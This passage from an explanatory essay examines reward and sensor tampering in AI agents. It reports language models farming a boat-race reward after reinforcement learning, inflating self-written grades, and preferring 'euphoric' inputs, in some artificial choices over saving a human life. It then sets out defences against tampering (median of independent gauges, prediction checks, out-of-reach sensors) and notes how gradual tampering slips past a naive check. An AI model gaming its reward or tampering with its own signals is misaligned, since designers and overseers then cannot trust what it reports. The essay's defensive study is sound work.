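| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

The gap in the first three rows is consistent with tampering, but it doesn't show that the models tampered on purpose. Çağatan and Zhao deliberately left the goal out of the prompt, so a model could have used the bucket while exploring. A model trying to exploit the bucket could also have collected far more than 13 points. In a boat-racing task, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its true score from −9 to 22, still well below the maximum of about 45. Missing instructions can therefore explain a good part of a poor score, but not necessarily all of it.

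Another grid world contains whisky, which gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random. All four models scored close to the estimated maximum there, so the whisky evidently did them little harm.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds. Tomato Watering wasn't among them, so the study didn't test whether training makes models tamper with sensors more. In the boat race, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile to collect its reward. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22 and a true score near zero, a gap they hadn't shown before training.

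This is farming, and it fits Turner's account fairly well. The models found the easy reward at once and never completed a lap, so training had no better behaviour to strengthen. Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes did not help in the two worlds where Çağatan and Zhao tried it. In one of those worlds, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. By the same process, a model that never came across a way to tamper could fail to learn tampering, but training would probably strengthen tampering if the model found a way early.

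### Inputs that models prefer

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* project offers a closer parallel to drugs. In 2026, Richard Ren and colleagues created inputs they call "euphorics" by searching for text and images that a model would choose over alternatives. One text describes sunlight, fresh bread and the company of loved ones. Some images look like noise to people. Although the search used only the models' choices, the inputs also raised the models' self-reported happiness and made their writing more positive.

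In artificial choices, some models preferred a euphoric text to saving a human life. The researchers also describe strong, repetitive seeking of these inputs and compare it to addiction. The models' choices aren't surprising, because the search was designed to find inputs they would choose. The spread of the effect to other measures is more informative.

In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) explains why even this is hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues put transcripts of two conversations into a model's context, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. The model might answer by reporting its own state, judging which conversation was better, or playing an assistant with feelings. Across 42 models, the correlation between these choices and separate happiness ratings averaged only 0.47.

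*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) finds that the strongest evidence for states like welfare comes from cases where researchers directly change a model's internal activity and its behaviour changes too. It also notes that self-reports match measured internal states in some models but only weakly in Gemma 3. A reported wellbeing score is therefore an unreliable sensor, even without tampering.

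A more useful test for homeostasis would be to offer the model the same euphoric input many times and measure whether its preference for the input declines, since a need should become less urgent as the agent meets it. If the preference stayed constant, the input would be more like the need-independent bonus for palatable food in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

### How far a prompt or a grade resembles an internal variable

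Many machines report their temperature or memory use without regulating anything. Candia-Rivera distinguishes this monitoring from interoception, in which a signal must describe the system's condition relative to what it needs to keep working, and must influence the system's choices. The signal must also belong to control loops that operate on different timescales, such as one that corrects a present deficit and another that prepares for a future one.

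| Quantity | Target level | Does the system depend on it to keep working? | Can the agent change the reading alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge in a homeostatic robot | Yes | Yes | If it can reach the gauge |
| Levels in *BioBlue* | Yes | No | No |
| Self-grade in Africa and Ting's experiment | No, higher is always better | No | Yes, the model writes it |
| Reported wellbeing in the study of euphorics | None established | Not as far as anyone knows | Yes, the model writes it |

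The *BioBlue* levels have the form of internal variables, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the readings can be treated as interoception. But the levels describe an imaginary body that the model controls from outside, and GPT-4o mini worked just as well at 10,978 units above the target as at the target.

A self-grade is less like an internal variable, because it doesn't measure anything the system needs. It is more like a sensor reading that the agent can set itself. Africa and Ting's experiment therefore gives evidence about what happens when reward depends on a signal the agent can write, but not about whether a setpoint or the danger of dying would change the result.

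### Protecting the sensors

A designer can add independent sensors, but the rule for combining them matters as much as their number. Suppose the true charge is 60 and the robot has two gauges. If the program averages their readings, faking one "full" reading raises the result to 80 and halves the robot's drive, from 0.40 to 0.20. If the program uses whichever reading is further from the setpoint, faking one gauge doesn't reduce the drive, but one broken gauge can mislead the robot. With three gauges, the program can use the middle reading, so that a single faked or broken gauge won't mislead the robot.

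The gauges also have to be independent in practice, since three displays on one wire amount to a single sensor. Africa and Ting provide some evidence that an outside measurement helps. Basing reward on an outside score removed the extra inflation, though it didn't make the models' own grades accurate.

A program can also compare each reading with a prediction of the body's state. If the robot uses 5 units per step, a charge of 60 should fall to 55. If the sensor instead reads 100 when the robot is away from a charger, the reading is 45 units above the prediction. The program can reject it and calculate the drive from 55, so the false reading adds no reward.

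Gradual tampering is harder to catch. If the program predicts each reading from the previous one, a robot can add 1 false unit per step and no reading will be more than 1 unit off. Predicting from the last full charge catches this, because the reading is 10 units too high after ten steps. But ordinary errors also accumulate, so if the robot uses 5.5 units per step instead of the expected 5, the prediction is 5 units off after ten steps without any tampering. The support for checking readings against predictions is mainly theoretical, such as Hibbard's argument for valuing the modelled state of the world. The check fails if the program learned its model from the same gauge.

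Putting the sensor out of the agent's reach has the most direct experimental support. Metoyer's agents usually learned DoorKey when they had no reset and almost never when they had one. A physical robot is harder to restrict than a simulated one, because a read-only temperature sensor stops it from editing the reading but not from holding a lamp to the sensor. Christov-Moore and colleagues stress that a physical agent's sensors are part of the world it acts on, so a designer can make tampering difficult but probably not impossible. *BioBlue* shows that a secure reading doesn't guarantee good regulation.

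The remaining measure is to let a slow, reliable signal correct a fast one, as the gut corrects taste. The correction has to be larger than the original reward, because the agent discounts later losses. Suppose a false taste earns a reward of 16, and five steps later a signal from the body shows that no food arrived. If the program then subtracts 16, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values that loss at 9.4, so the false taste still yields a net gain of 6.6. To cancel the gain, the program has to subtract about 27, which is 16 divided by 0.9⁵.

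Alternatively, the program could withhold all reward until the slow signal arrives. That removes the gain but makes it harder for the agent to learn which action led to the reward. The evidence for slow correction comes mostly from the feeding experiments and is mixed. Mice learned a flavour's calories within one meal, but rats kept choosing saccharin over many sessions.
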